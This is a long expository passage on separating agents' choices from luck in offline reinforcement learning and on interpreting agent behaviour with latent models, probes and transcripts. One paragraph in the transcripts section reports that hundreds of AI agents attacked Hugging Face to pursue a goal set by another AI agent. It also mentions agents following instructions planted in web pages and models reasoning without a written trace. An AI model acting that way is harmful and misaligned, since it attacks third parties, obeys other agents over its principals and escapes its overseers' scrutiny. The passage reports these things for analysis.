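Villaflor and colleagues designed SPLT Transformer (short for SeParated Latent Trajectory Transformer) to avoid this bias. It works as follows:

1. One encoder turns a stretch of driving into a policy code, and another turns the same stretch into a world code. Each code has at most four on-or-off values.
2. A policy decoder predicts each action from the history and the policy code. A world decoder predicts the next state, reward and return from the history, the latest action and the world code.
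3. When driving, the system simulates every combination of the two codes, at most 16 × 16 = 256.
4. It finds the worst return for each policy code, picks the policy code whose worst return is highest, takes the first action, and starts again.

In the two-action example, this procedure picks the second action, whose worst reward is 4. Villaflor and colleagues intend a policy code to represent behavior such as following closely or hanging back, and a world code to represent things such as whether an oncoming car will turn.

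They tested the system in three simulations. In the simplest, a car follows another that either brakes hard at the last moment or speeds away, with equal probability. The follower earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The other two, NoCrash and Leaderboard, use the CARLA driving simulator.

| Method | Following: return | Following: runs without a crash | NoCrash: success | Leaderboard: score |
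|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return | 28.5 | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned return | 73.4 | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 |
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 |
| Implicit Q-learning | – | – | 99.0% | 66.5 |

The car-following test is good evidence of the bias. When conditioned on the highest return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked, while SPLT Transformer did about as well as the best controller in the data. The CARLA results are less clear because SPLT Transformer and the hand-tuned Decision Transformer differ by less than the variation between training runs, though the tuning relied on knowledge of the test conditions that a real user might lack. Implicit Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value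 of actions and has no separate codes, did best on NoCrash.

None of these tests checks whether the codes represent what their designers intended. Planning for the worst case may also explain much of the gain, since it makes a driver cautious whether or not the policy code also encodes luck.

### Removing luck from the code

Yang and colleagues object that SPLT Transformer's codes can still contain information about chance events, because both encoders take in the whole stretch of driving. The KL term in a VAE's training objective limits how much information a code holds, whether that information is about choices or luck. A large weight on the term leaves the code with little information about what the driver will do, while a small weight lets in information about luck. Villaflor and colleagues used weights between 0.0001 and 0.01.

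The objection shows that a leak is possible, but not how much harm it does. By the time the driver turns, SPLT Transformer's policy decoder already has the colour of the light in its history, so it doesn't need to get the colour from the code. A leak would be more useful to the decoder if the driver reacted to something before it appeared in the recording, for example by braking for a light beyond the sensor's range. The world decoder also doesn't receive the policy code, so the planner still tests each policy against several possible worlds. Yang and colleagues compared their method with a VAE that has one code for the future, not with SPLT Transformer.

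Their method, Dichotomy of Control, requires that at every step t

MI(sₜ₊₁; z | hₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(rₜ; z | hₜ, aₜ) = 0

Here hₜ is the history through the present state, rₜ is the reward, and MI is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Given the history and the action, the code must not further reduce uncertainty about what the world does next. The code "turned" breaks this rule by one bit, because it removes all the uncertainty about a light equally likely to be red or green.

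Some codes do satisfy the constraint. Suppose that half the drivers turn on red and half wait. The encoder can then use two codes, as long as it assigns the green trips at random:

| Trip | Share of trips | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, driver turns | 25% | A |
| Red light, driver waits | 25% | B |
| Green light, driver goes straight | 50% | A or B, at random |

Half the trips with each code now have a red light, so the code doesn't reveal the colour. Trips coded A average 5 minutes and trips coded B average 6, which are the true averages for drivers who always turned or always waited on red.

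Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so Yang and colleagues estimate it with an extra network, f. The network receives the history, the action and the code, and learns to tell the real next state and reward from ones drawn at random from the dataset. If the code leaks luck, f does better. Training adjusts f to maximise the second part of this loss, and the encoder and policy to minimise the whole:

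loss = −Σ log π(aₜ|hₜ,z) + β × (success of f)

The first part rewards codes that help predict the driver's actions, and β sets the penalty for a leak. The system also learns which codes are likely from a given starting state and learns V(z), the average return of rollouts with code z. To act, it draws many codes, picks the one with the highest value, and follows the policy for that code.

Yang and colleagues prove that V(z) then equals the average return this policy will actually achieve, a property they call consistency. Given the code, the probability of a rollout is still a product of policy terms and dynamics terms. The constraint makes the dynamics terms equal the true ones, so the rollouts grouped under a code have the same distribution as those its policy would produce.

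The proof assumes that the leak is zero, that the policy and value fit the data perfectly, and that outcomes, given the history and the action, have the same probabilities in the data as in the real environment. In practice, a penalty only reduces the leak, and f may be too weak to detect all of it. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good policy, since a system that gave every rollout the same code would be perfectly consistent but would only imitate the average driver.

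On the slot machines, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible win rate however different the machines were. Yang and colleagues also tested it on FrozenLake, a grid where the player sometimes slips sideways. When 30% of the recorded moves were random, all the methods did about equally well. At 70%, Decision Transformer and the VAE had little advantage over plain imitation, but Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. On simulated bodies with added noise, Dichotomy of Control and the VAE generally beat Decision Transformer, and Dichotomy of Control's advantage was larger on harder tasks such as the humanoid. The researchers tried three penalty strengths for the VAE and only one for their own method, so extra penalty tuning doesn't explain their method's lead.

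### Grouping rollouts by what the agent did

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) had already proposed a similar remedy, ESPER, in *You Can't Count on Luck*. ESPER sorts rollouts into clusters by training two networks against each other. One is trained to predict the next state from the history and the cluster. The other is trained to assign clusters that make this prediction fail but keep enough information to predict the agent's actions. ESPER then replaces each rollout's return with its cluster's average return, and trains a policy to produce the actions that go with a given average.

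Averaging works because a cluster of similar behaviour includes its unlucky runs. In one test, a safe action always earned 1, while a gamble sometimes earned 1 but averaged a loss of 2.5. A third of the recorded runs that earned 1 had taken the gamble, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 should earn about −0.17 on average. Decision Transformer earned −0.02, a difference within the variation between runs, and ESPER earned 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, Decision Transformer won 57% of games and ESPER won 81%. Conservative Q-learning, a strong method based on estimated values, won 70%. Using all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5% of them did not improve the model conditioned on returns.

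Paster and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They trained several versions of ESPER on the gambling task, and the versions whose clusters helped to predict the next state scored worse. This is better evidence for the principle than the game scores, which could depend on other features of the system.

Yang and colleagues criticise ESPER for protecting against random changes of state but not against random rewards. They also object that it combines different behaviours into one policy if they have the same average return. For example, a tailgater who sometimes crashes and a cautious driver who is always slow might have equal average returns, but a mixture of the two could be worse than either.

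Their third criticism doesn't involve luck. Suppose an agent picks 0 or 1 twice, and one cluster contains the rollouts where both picks were the same, with each pick being 0 half the time. A policy without access to its first pick will choose the second at random, so half its rollouts will belong to the other cluster. Giving the policy access to its first pick avoids this, and the theorem of Paster and colleagues allows the policy to use the whole history. An agent may therefore need memory to carry out a plan that is a pattern over a whole rollout.

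### Acting for reasons that nobody recorded

These remedies compare what happened with what one would predict from the history, so they depend on the history containing whatever the agent responded to. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where it doesn't. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the recordings show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. A model trained on these recordings learns that opening either box leads to a prize.

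That prediction is correct when the expert chooses. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random, so the true chance of a prize is one half, but it still predicts a prize with certainty. It makes this error because it treats its own action as evidence about where the prize is, which Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written do(a). If θ is the hidden fact and o the outcome, the two ways of updating are:

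- Ordinary conditioning: p(θ|a,o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a|θ) × p(o|θ,a)
- Intervention: p(θ|do(a),o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o|θ,a)

The second drops p(a|θ), the probability that the expert would choose this action given θ. The model can still learn from the action's results, but it no longer treats having taken the action as evidence about θ.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with five slot machines. The best machine pays 75% of the time and the others 25%, while the expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model, initially 20% sure that machine 3 is the best, plays it and loses. Ordinary conditioning raises this probability to 33%, because the expert favors the best machine, so the play counts as evidence for machine 3 and outweighs the loss. Treating the play as an intervention lowers it to about 8%. In three sample runs of 20 plays, the model using ordinary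 conditioning settled on the wrong machine twice. With interventions, it mostly played the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Asking for a high return can be another case of self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing the target is itself an action, so conditioning on it gives false information about hidden facts. Dichotomy of Control also fails in the boxes example. The recorded reward is always the prize, so no code can contain any information about it, and every code passes the test. The method then predicts a certain prize when the real chance is one half. Its guarantee fails because outcomes in the data don't have the same probabilities as outcomes in the environment.

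A model can learn the right behaviour by choosing its own actions while an expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done. No such expert is available with a fixed set of recordings. Ortega and colleagues conclude that recordings alone are not enough in general, however many there are, and that the modeller must assume something about the hidden facts. The problem is small when the observations nearly reveal those facts.

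### Newer work on hidden reasons

SPLT Transformer, ESPER and Dichotomy of Control all date from 2022, and their benchmark scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the difficulty they addressed has reappeared in newer systems. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) demonstrated self-delusion in small Decision Transformers and identified a related error that makes a model too cautious. In one of their games, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players who won, two-thirds had started with a heart, because most who started with a diamond later chose a heart and lost. A model conditioned on winning therefore usually starts with a heart, even though if it started with a diamond, it would choose the other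 two diamonds and win.

Retraining the model on its own games corrects this. In this example, the share of games that start with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and continues toward 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes both errors in the limit. But the model has to play the game to produce the new data, so someone who has only recordings can't do this.

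Language models show an effect that resembles self-delusion. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's earlier mistakes in a long task make further mistakes more likely, and that asking it to check its work doesn't fully fix this. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect doesn't depend on model size but disappears when the model reasons before answering. The earlier mistakes may act as evidence that the author of the text is careless, which would make this self-delusion, but these experiments don't test this.

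*Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) presents L-MAP, a system that gives codes to short sequences of actions. L-MAP assigns these codes without using the return, since the same sequence could otherwise receive different codes when only the returns differed. Its planner then averages over possible outcomes instead of searching for a lucky one. L-MAP beat Trajectory Transformer on simulated bodies with random dynamics.

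Even with the return hidden, recorded actions can leak information about chance events. If a recorded sequence is "go forward, then turn", and the driver turned because the light changed, the sequence reveals that the light changed. L-MAP reduces this problem by carrying out only the first action before planning again.

Other researchers have studied what the recordings leave out. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a driving example in which an imitator that lacks some of the expert's information ends up accelerating at random. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulate a four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns in the recordings, so an ordinary imitator learns to rely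 on it and turns into walls when the wind changes.

Methods that did not account for misleading readings almost never reached the goal. Two new methods that leave out these readings achieved about 90% of the expert's success rate on average across the tasks. But researchers must give these methods a diagram of which variables affect which so that they can identify the misleading readings.

A recorded action may itself be partly luck. Suppose a gust shakes the handle of the cart, so that the force sensor records the operator's push plus a jolt. The gust also moves the cart, so the jolts go along with the cart's movements, and an imitator may copy them as if she had intended them. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate the two by using older history. If gusts die away within k steps, whatever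 happened k steps ago is unrelated to the present jolt, and

E[aₜ | hₜ₋ₖ] = E[intended action | hₜ₋ₖ]

This holds if the jolts simply add to the intended action and average to zero. The modeller also has to know roughly how long gusts last, and the method works less well when they last longer. Under these assumptions, Shao and colleagues' method can recover the best prediction of the intended action given the history, but not the private information the expert was responding to.

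### Plans that react to events

The constraint in Dichotomy of Control identifies the plan, meaning the rule for choosing actions over a whole rollout. The individual actions were already recorded, and the goal remains undetermined, since one driver may turn on red to save time and another because they hate sitting still. A code that meets the constraint describes what a driver would do in each situation, not what happened on a particular trip. If the light was green, the encoder assigned the part of the code that covers red lights at random, so that part gives no information about whether that driver turns on red.

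Reacting to events doesn't by itself break the constraint. The light is already part of the history when the driver turns, so the code may describe a rule that depends on it. A simpler constraint would require the driver's final position to be unrelated to the lights once we know the code, but this would be too strict. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) explains that when a policy responds to outside noise, the part of the future that the agent controls generally depends on the noise too, even for a known code.

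But recordings may not show which reactions belong to the same plan. Suppose drivers also differ on green, where some hurry and others dawdle, and each recorded trip has just one junction. If the four kinds of trip are equally common, two pairs of plans fit:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Turn on red, hurry on green | Wait on red, dawdle on green |
| Second pair | Turn on red, dawdle on green | Wait on red, hurry on green |

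Both pairs meet the constraint and predict the recorded actions equally well, and each code's predicted return is correct. They give different predictions for what a driver who turned on red would have done on green, and no trip contains both a red and a green light. Paster and colleagues mention that, similarly, many different clusterings can fit one dataset in ESPER.

Longer recordings can separate choice from luck if the same driver meets both colours, because the code must then account for both reactions at once. For rare events, such as a child running into the road, there may never be enough recordings of the same driver.

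## What a latent model of behaviour can tell an interpreter

A recording may show that a driver turned at a red light, but an interpreter also wants to know what habit the turn belongs to and what it was for. Latent models of behaviour can help identify habits by placing similar rollouts close together without using labels. A person then describes what the rollouts in each cluster have in common. How much that description reveals about the agent depends on which parts of the separation between agent and world the model learned from the data and which parts its designers built in.

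### Joint and individual latents

Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, introduced MOHBA, a method for analysing groups of agents from recordings of their states and actions. It doesn't need the agents' rewards or any access to their internals. Each rollout has a joint latent w, which describes what the group did as a whole, and each agent i has an individual latent zᵢ, which describes its own behaviour. The model assumes that a rollout comes about like this:

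1. The joint latent w comes from a prior.
2. Each agent's zᵢ comes from a distribution that depends on w.
3. At every step, each agent picks its action from its own policy, πᵢ(aᵢ|s,zᵢ).
4. The world moves to the next state according to T(s'|s,a), where a is the combination of all the agents' actions.

As in an ordinary VAE, encoders read the whole rollout and estimate its latents. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the recordings:

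E[Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ|s,zᵢ)] − β × (E[Σ KL(q(zᵢ|rollout) ‖ p(zᵢ|w))] + KL(q(w|rollout) ‖ p(w)))

The first sum runs over all steps and agents, and is high when the latents help predict the recorded actions. The second term links the two levels by keeping each individual latent close to what the joint latent predicts. The last term keeps the joint latent close to its prior, and β sets the weight of both penalties.

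The world dynamics T drop out of this bound, as they do when someone fits a policy to recorded actions, because training can't change them. Omidshafiei and colleagues can leave them out because the latents don't affect T. If w also affected how the world responds, the dynamics would be T(s'|s,a,w), the term would have to stay, and w could describe facts about the world, such as the weather, as easily as it describes the agents.

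MOHBA therefore keeps the boundary between agents and world already given in the recording, which lists each agent's actions, rather than discovering one. It also assumes that one latent per agent is enough to describe a whole rollout. The model finds which behaviours resemble one another and which behaviours of different agents occur together.

As in SPLT Transformer, the latents can still encode luck, because the encoders take the whole rollout as input. Suppose the cart's operator rests for a step after every headwind. The policy receives only the current state, and the cart's position doesn't reveal the last gust, so a latent that recorded the headwinds would help predict when she rests. That latent would mix the operator's choices with luck, even though the model's equations separate the two.

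### What the clusters show

In the simplest test of MOHBA, three simulated agents started at the same point and earned rewards for climbing any of three equally distant hills. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained the group 50 times and saved a rollout every 200 steps, which gave them 25,000 rollouts of 50 steps each. Two of the training runs ended with similar total rewards, although the agents had gone to different hills. The joint latents showed this difference, and the individual latents showed that only one agent behaved the same way in both runs.

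In another task, two agents could each go to region A or region B and earned nothing if both went to B. Each agent learned both behaviours, but the joint latents formed three main clusters instead of four, because the agents had not learned to go to B together.

Individual latents also made the agents' actions easier to predict. On the hills, MOHBA's prediction error was 1.3, compared with 6.9 for a similar model with only a joint latent. But the clusters were about equally tight in both models, so the better predictions don't show that MOHBA's clusters are better.

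MOHBA's clusters separate agents by their plans, and agents with the same goal can follow different plans. All the agents had the same task, which they could complete by climbing any hill, so an agent that always climbs the top-left hill may only have settled on it during training. The mathematician Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that agents often don't adopt the reward they were trained on as their goal, so a real preference for that hill is also possible. The clusters would look the same in either case.

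A harder test used OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which two hiders and two seekers can move boxes and ramps. OpenAI released agents from several stages of training, and people labelled the four stages used in this test "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". Omidshafiei and colleagues collected 100 rollouts from each stage, shuffled them and trained MOHBA without the labels. The clusters matched the labels well, both for the group and for individual agents. Every rollout started from a random layout, so the latents must contain something about the agents' policies in addition to any effect of the layout.

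However, each rollout is labelled by its stage, so a rollout from the fort-building stage counts as fort building even if nobody built a fort in it. Agents from different stages may also differ in unlabelled ways, such as how fast they move, and those differences alone could produce clusters. The match is good evidence that MOHBA can tell four policies apart, but weaker evidence that its latents represent forts and ramps. It also doesn't test whether MOHBA can separate agents from the world, since the rules of the game were the same throughout.

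### A goal variable that includes the walls

In *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference*, Zolotas and Demiris (2021) present DiSCVAE, a model meant to help a robotic wheelchair infer what its user is trying to do. It describes each short recording with a global variable, which is constant throughout, and a local variable, which changes at every step. They interpret the global variable as the user's goal and its clusters as intentions. The local variable covers both the user's actions and the dynamics, so DiSCVAE does not separate policies from dynamics as the later MOHBA does.

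Eight people drove the wheelchair through three mapped environments, following arrows that showed them where to go. This produced 8,883 two-second recordings of joystick commands and laser measurements of the distance to nearby obstacles. The model had to reconstruct the commands and the measurements, and it could use both of its variables for each.

A corridor changes about as little in two seconds as an intention does, so nothing in this design prevents the "goal" variable from encoding the corridor. The results suggest that it did. When Zolotas and Demiris generated new recordings from different clusters, recordings from some clusters had obstacles close around the chair, and those from others had open space. Their labels for "intent" also combined six manoeuvres, such as reversing or turning left on the spot, with whether the surroundings were narrow or wide, so a variable that mixed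 the user's intent with the surroundings could score well.

A simple classifier using the global variable matched these labels 82.3% of the time in an environment the model had never seen, compared with 56.3% for a network trained directly on the labels. This is strong evidence that the variable helps recognise manoeuvres in their surroundings. It is much weaker evidence about goals in the sense used here, since reversing is an action or a short plan, and people reverse for many reasons. The arrows gave the experimenters a record of where each user was supposed to go, but the labels weren't based on it.

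The separation also depended heavily on the size of the local variable. Enlarging it from 16 numbers to 64 cut accuracy on validation data from 77.9% to 22.9%, probably because the larger variable could hold nearly everything and left little for the global one to encode. The model's predictions improved slightly, so someone without labels would have had a reason to choose the version with the worse separation. Zolotas and Demiris say that claiming disentanglement would require a study of whether users find the representations interpretable or helpful.

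### What the agent expected to happen

People often explain an action by the outcome the agent expected. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that such explanations can't in general be recovered from a common type of trained agent, which learns the long-run value Q(s,a) of each action and chooses the action with the highest value.

The proof uses the example of an agent at a fork that can go left or right. On either road, a good second move earns 2 and a bad one earns 1. Once the agent has learned the best moves, being at the fork is worth 2, and so is each first move. Someone who looks at the value of the fork can't tell whether the agent expects to go left or right, because it is 2 either way.

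The theorem applies when more than one policy is optimal, and to agents that learn values without keeping the predictions behind them. It doesn't cover a planner that simulates the future explicitly, since one can inspect the simulation. Someone with access to the whole policy and the environment could also run an agent that learns values and see which road it takes, but this shows what the agent does, which may differ from what it learned to expect. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of experience, and it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21. Running this agent would show that it stops early, but not the mistaken belief that causes it to stop.

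Their remedy is to collect the missing information during training. Alongside Q, the agent learns a belief map H(s,a), which holds the expected number of future visits to every combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Each time the agent updates Q, it makes the matching update to H:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α × (1ₛₐ + γH(s',a*) − H(s,a))

Here 1ₛₐ marks the present state and action, a* is the action with the highest value in the next state, and α is the learning rate. Multiplying each entry of H by its reward and adding up the results gives Q. If the agent at the fork expects to go left and then make the good move, its map contains a 1 for each of those moves. Their rewards are 0 and 2, which add up to the value of 2, and the map now also shows the route the agent expects to take.

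Yau and colleagues prove that H and Q always agree when both are tables that start at zero. For neural networks the agreement is only approximate. The method also has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help with an agent that someone else has already trained, or with a person on video.

### Transcripts of language model agents

Language model agents write text and call tools, and they leave an unusually clear record. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn of a transcript into an observation, a thought and an action. The transcript marks which text came from the agent and which came from a tool, so nobody has to infer the actions from changes in the world. An interpreter can count how often the agent runs a given command in a given situation, and separately how often the command works.

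The marks don't show why the agent acted. A tool may return a web page that contains instructions, and if the agent follows them, its next command is its own action, but the idea came from the page. Levine describes a hacking incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents attacked the site Hugging Face to pursue a goal another AI agent had given them. The investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, but the agents produced that text too, and it may leave out some of what influenced their actions. Levine notes that new models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

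The marks also don't always show what caused a change in the world. If a file differs between two readings, the agent may have changed it with an earlier command, or another program may have.

Some analyses model agent and world together. *ATLAS*, by Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), turns transcripts into a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them. A language model first sorts the agent's commands and the tools' replies into broad categories. An algorithm then merges points in the transcripts with similar futures. Each state in the chain combines a type of action with a type of reply, so the chain describes both the agent's strategy and the system's response. A 30% chance of moving to a successful state might mean that the agent picks the right command 30% of the time and the command always works, or that the agent picks it 60% of the time and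 the command works half the time.

The transcripts contain the separate counts, so this ambiguity is easy to remove, unlike the one in the television puzzle. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention a related algorithm that would learn a Markov decision process instead. The chains are still useful for finding loops and common routes to success, and guidance from them helped much smaller models with the same tasks. The useful knowledge in the chains may be mostly about the tasks, though, since a route that works for one agent often works for another. The chains also don't explain individual steps. In one example, the agent usually kept exploring after it had found what it needed, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they don't know exactly why.

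Gao, Sun and colleagues instead offer a shared vocabulary of 10 actions, such as planning, reasoning and executing, divided into 46 subactions and 120 finer categories. They built it from 565 descriptions of behaviour in research papers. A language model then applies it to transcripts. Two people who independently coded 20 new descriptions agreed closely on the 10 actions, with a kappa of 0.87. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

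Profiles built from these categories reflect the tasks as well as the agents. In 100 transcripts from each of two programming agents, executing made up 29.5% of SWE-Agent's labelled behaviour and 17.3% of HyperAgent's, while reasoning made up 15.7% and 24.0%. Gao and colleagues point out that the two samples contained different programming problems, which may account for some of the gap. Giving both agents the same problems would remove this explanation.

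The finer categories can suggest why a run failed. In one failed run, SWE-Agent wrote that it ought to test its change, noted that it couldn't, and submitted it anyway. In a larger sample, this pattern appeared in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. If those five runs had been distributed at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the pattern is a lead but not an established cause of failure. Gao and colleagues say that using the finer categories for diagnosis needs further validation.

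### Comparing actions with decoded beliefs

An agent that takes a wrong turn may have the wrong goal or a mistaken model of its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish these two explanations by examining the agent's internals. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes to a marked square, one move at a time, with the whole maze in view.

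Some of Arghal and colleagues' evidence comes from behaviour alone. The model did about equally well when they rotated or reflected a maze or swapped its start and finish, as one would expect of an agent heading for the goal. But in mazes with a key and no door, the useless key distracted it. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

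They then trained probes, which are small networks, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activations. On 11-by-11 mazes, a linear probe identified 39.1% of squares correctly and a nonlinear one 75.7%. The nonlinear probe usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but reconstructed the walls imprecisely. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze, which suggests that many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

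This is suggestive, but some wrong moves will be right on an inaccurate map by chance, since there are only four directions and more than one may be right. The model's moves also generally fitted the true maze slightly better than the reconstructed one. If the model acted on exactly the reconstructed maze, its moves should fit that maze better. Arghal and colleagues think this is because the probe was limited to one square each for the agent and the goal, while the model's representation was spread over several. Allowing several candidate squares improved the fit, though extra candidates may also make any move more likely to count as right.

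Changing the activations would be a more direct test. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of them with activations from mazes where the agent or goal stood elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the maze description or just before the answer. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the places where the probes read the map, had no effect. The probes therefore found information about the maze, but not necessarily where the model uses it.

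### What a capable agent's choices reveal about its world

One can also learn about an agent's world without examining the agent's internals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of goals, its policy reveals the probabilities that govern its environment.

The method is to ask the agent to make bets. Suppose an interpreter wants to know how often a push moves the cart two metres, which is a quarter of the time when the gusts follow model A. The interpreter asks the operator to bet on 100 future pushes. She rests first to bet that at most k of them will move the cart two metres, and pushes first to bet that more than k will. A capable operator will bet on "more" for every k up to 24 and on "at most" from 25 onwards. The interpreter can infer the probability from her switch at 25 out of 100, even if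 she never mentions the wind.

The more steps the agent can handle, the more precise the answer. If n is the greatest number of subgoals it can pursue in sequence, P is the true probability and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent, then the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.25 and n = 101, the error bound is about 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.19 for one that succeeds a tenth as often as it could. Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

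The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can reach any state from any other and sees the state fully, and that its policy is deterministic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that randomise, as long as they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

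This is consistent with the argument that behaviour doesn't determine an agent's goals, because here the interpreter sets them. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model, and Richens and colleagues infer a model from a policy and its goals. Their method also needs an agent that will accept new goals, so one could try it on a language model agent, but not on a film of an operator who only ever heads for the shed.

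The method recovers the world's real dynamics, to the extent that the agent's success depends on them. Recovering the agent's own beliefs would require assuming instead that it acts almost optimally according to those beliefs. The theorem shows that the information is present in the policy, but not that the agent consults a model when it plans.

### Testing a claimed separation

Researchers commonly support a claim of separation with one of four tests: training a linear probe on the latents, swapping latents between rollouts, changing the dynamics, or comparing models trained from different random seeds. Wrong models of the cart can pass three of them:

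| Test | Wrong model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for choice | Rotated factors u and v | Perfect score |
| Swapping pushes and gusts between rollouts | Model B, with the lazy operator | Realistic films |
| Removing the wind | Model B | Predicts an advance on 50% of steps, when the true figure is 80% |
| Comparing random seeds | Two codes chosen by reconstruction loss | All runs agree, and are right 75% of the time |

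A linear probe can recover choice from u and v, although both factors mix choice with luck. As with LAOM's large codes, a good score shows only that the information is present. Checking that a latent is free of other information requires probing for what shouldn't be there, for example by testing whether the policy latent helps to predict the next gust. A poor score is also hard to interpret, as the gap between linear and nonlinear probes in the maze study shows. Richens and colleagues add that because people train probes with labels, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe or both. When Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's planned moves, they addressed this problem by trying probes of several sizes. The largest didn't consistently do best, which suggests that the probes weren't simply solving the mazes themselves.

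Swapping latents shows what each latent does within the model. It is most useful when someone knows what the result should look like, as in the swap test on robot video. Otherwise, a model can pass if its parts fit together, even if they don't match the real agent and world. Model B passes because its pushes and gusts are independent, so any combination looks like a real film. In MOHBA, the design allows a swapped latent to change only the agents' actions. A swap may also require the model to predict something that never happened in the data, such as a driver turning on green, and a strange result is then only weak evidence about the separation.

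Changing the dynamics is the most demanding test, because it checks a prediction that depends on separating the agent from the dynamics correctly. Levine gives the example of a thermostat that someone has wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. Watching the thermostat in its usual surroundings would never have revealed this. However, the agent may change its habits when the world changes, and this could make the correct model look wrong, for example if an operator pushes less on calm days. The change also has to affect the dynamics, which it did not in the wheelchair study. The new environment had different walls, but the chair still responded to the joystick in the same way, so the 82.3% shows that the model works in new surroundings but doesn't show that it separates the user from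 the chair.

Disagreement between seeds is more informative than agreement, because runs that agree may share a mistake. If two well-trained models predict equally well but split the data differently, even after their latents are renamed to match, the data and the training method haven't determined the split. Similar accuracy across seeds is weaker evidence than agreement on the split, because equally accurate models can have quite different clusters. The wheelchair model's accuracy varied by only about 1.8 percentage points over ten seeds, but this doesn't show that the seeds produced similar clusters.

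### Claims about action, plan and goal

If a recording lists the agent's actions separately, an interpreter can say what the agent did at each step without a latent model. If there is only video, the interpreter must add either some recorded actions or an assumption about the world to support the same claim, and should say which. A latent code that predicts the next frame well doesn't justify the claim.

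An interpreter can make claims about plans that go beyond individual actions, but not much beyond the situations in the recordings. From MOHBA's results, an interpreter can reasonably say that the agents in one training run all went to the top-left hill and that another group split up, but not where the first group would have gone if that hill had been blocked. These claims also depend on the recordings including whatever the agents responded to, since otherwise a cluster may describe the agents' circumstances instead of their habits. Rollouts from the same agent in different circumstances are the best protection against this mistake.

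A latent model supports claims about goals only when combined with assumptions about the agent, such as what it knows and how sensibly it acts. If the operator knows where the shed is and usually acts sensibly, her pushes are good evidence that she wants the cart there. Without some such assumption, the planner-reward argument applies however clean the clusters are. These assumptions are easier to check with language model agents, because an experimenter can assign a goal and see whether the agent still pursues it when the maze changes. GPT-OSS-20B mostly moved towards the goal it was given, though useless keys sometimes drew it off course. These detours don't establish that it wanted the keys, because a habit learned from games would produce the same behaviour.
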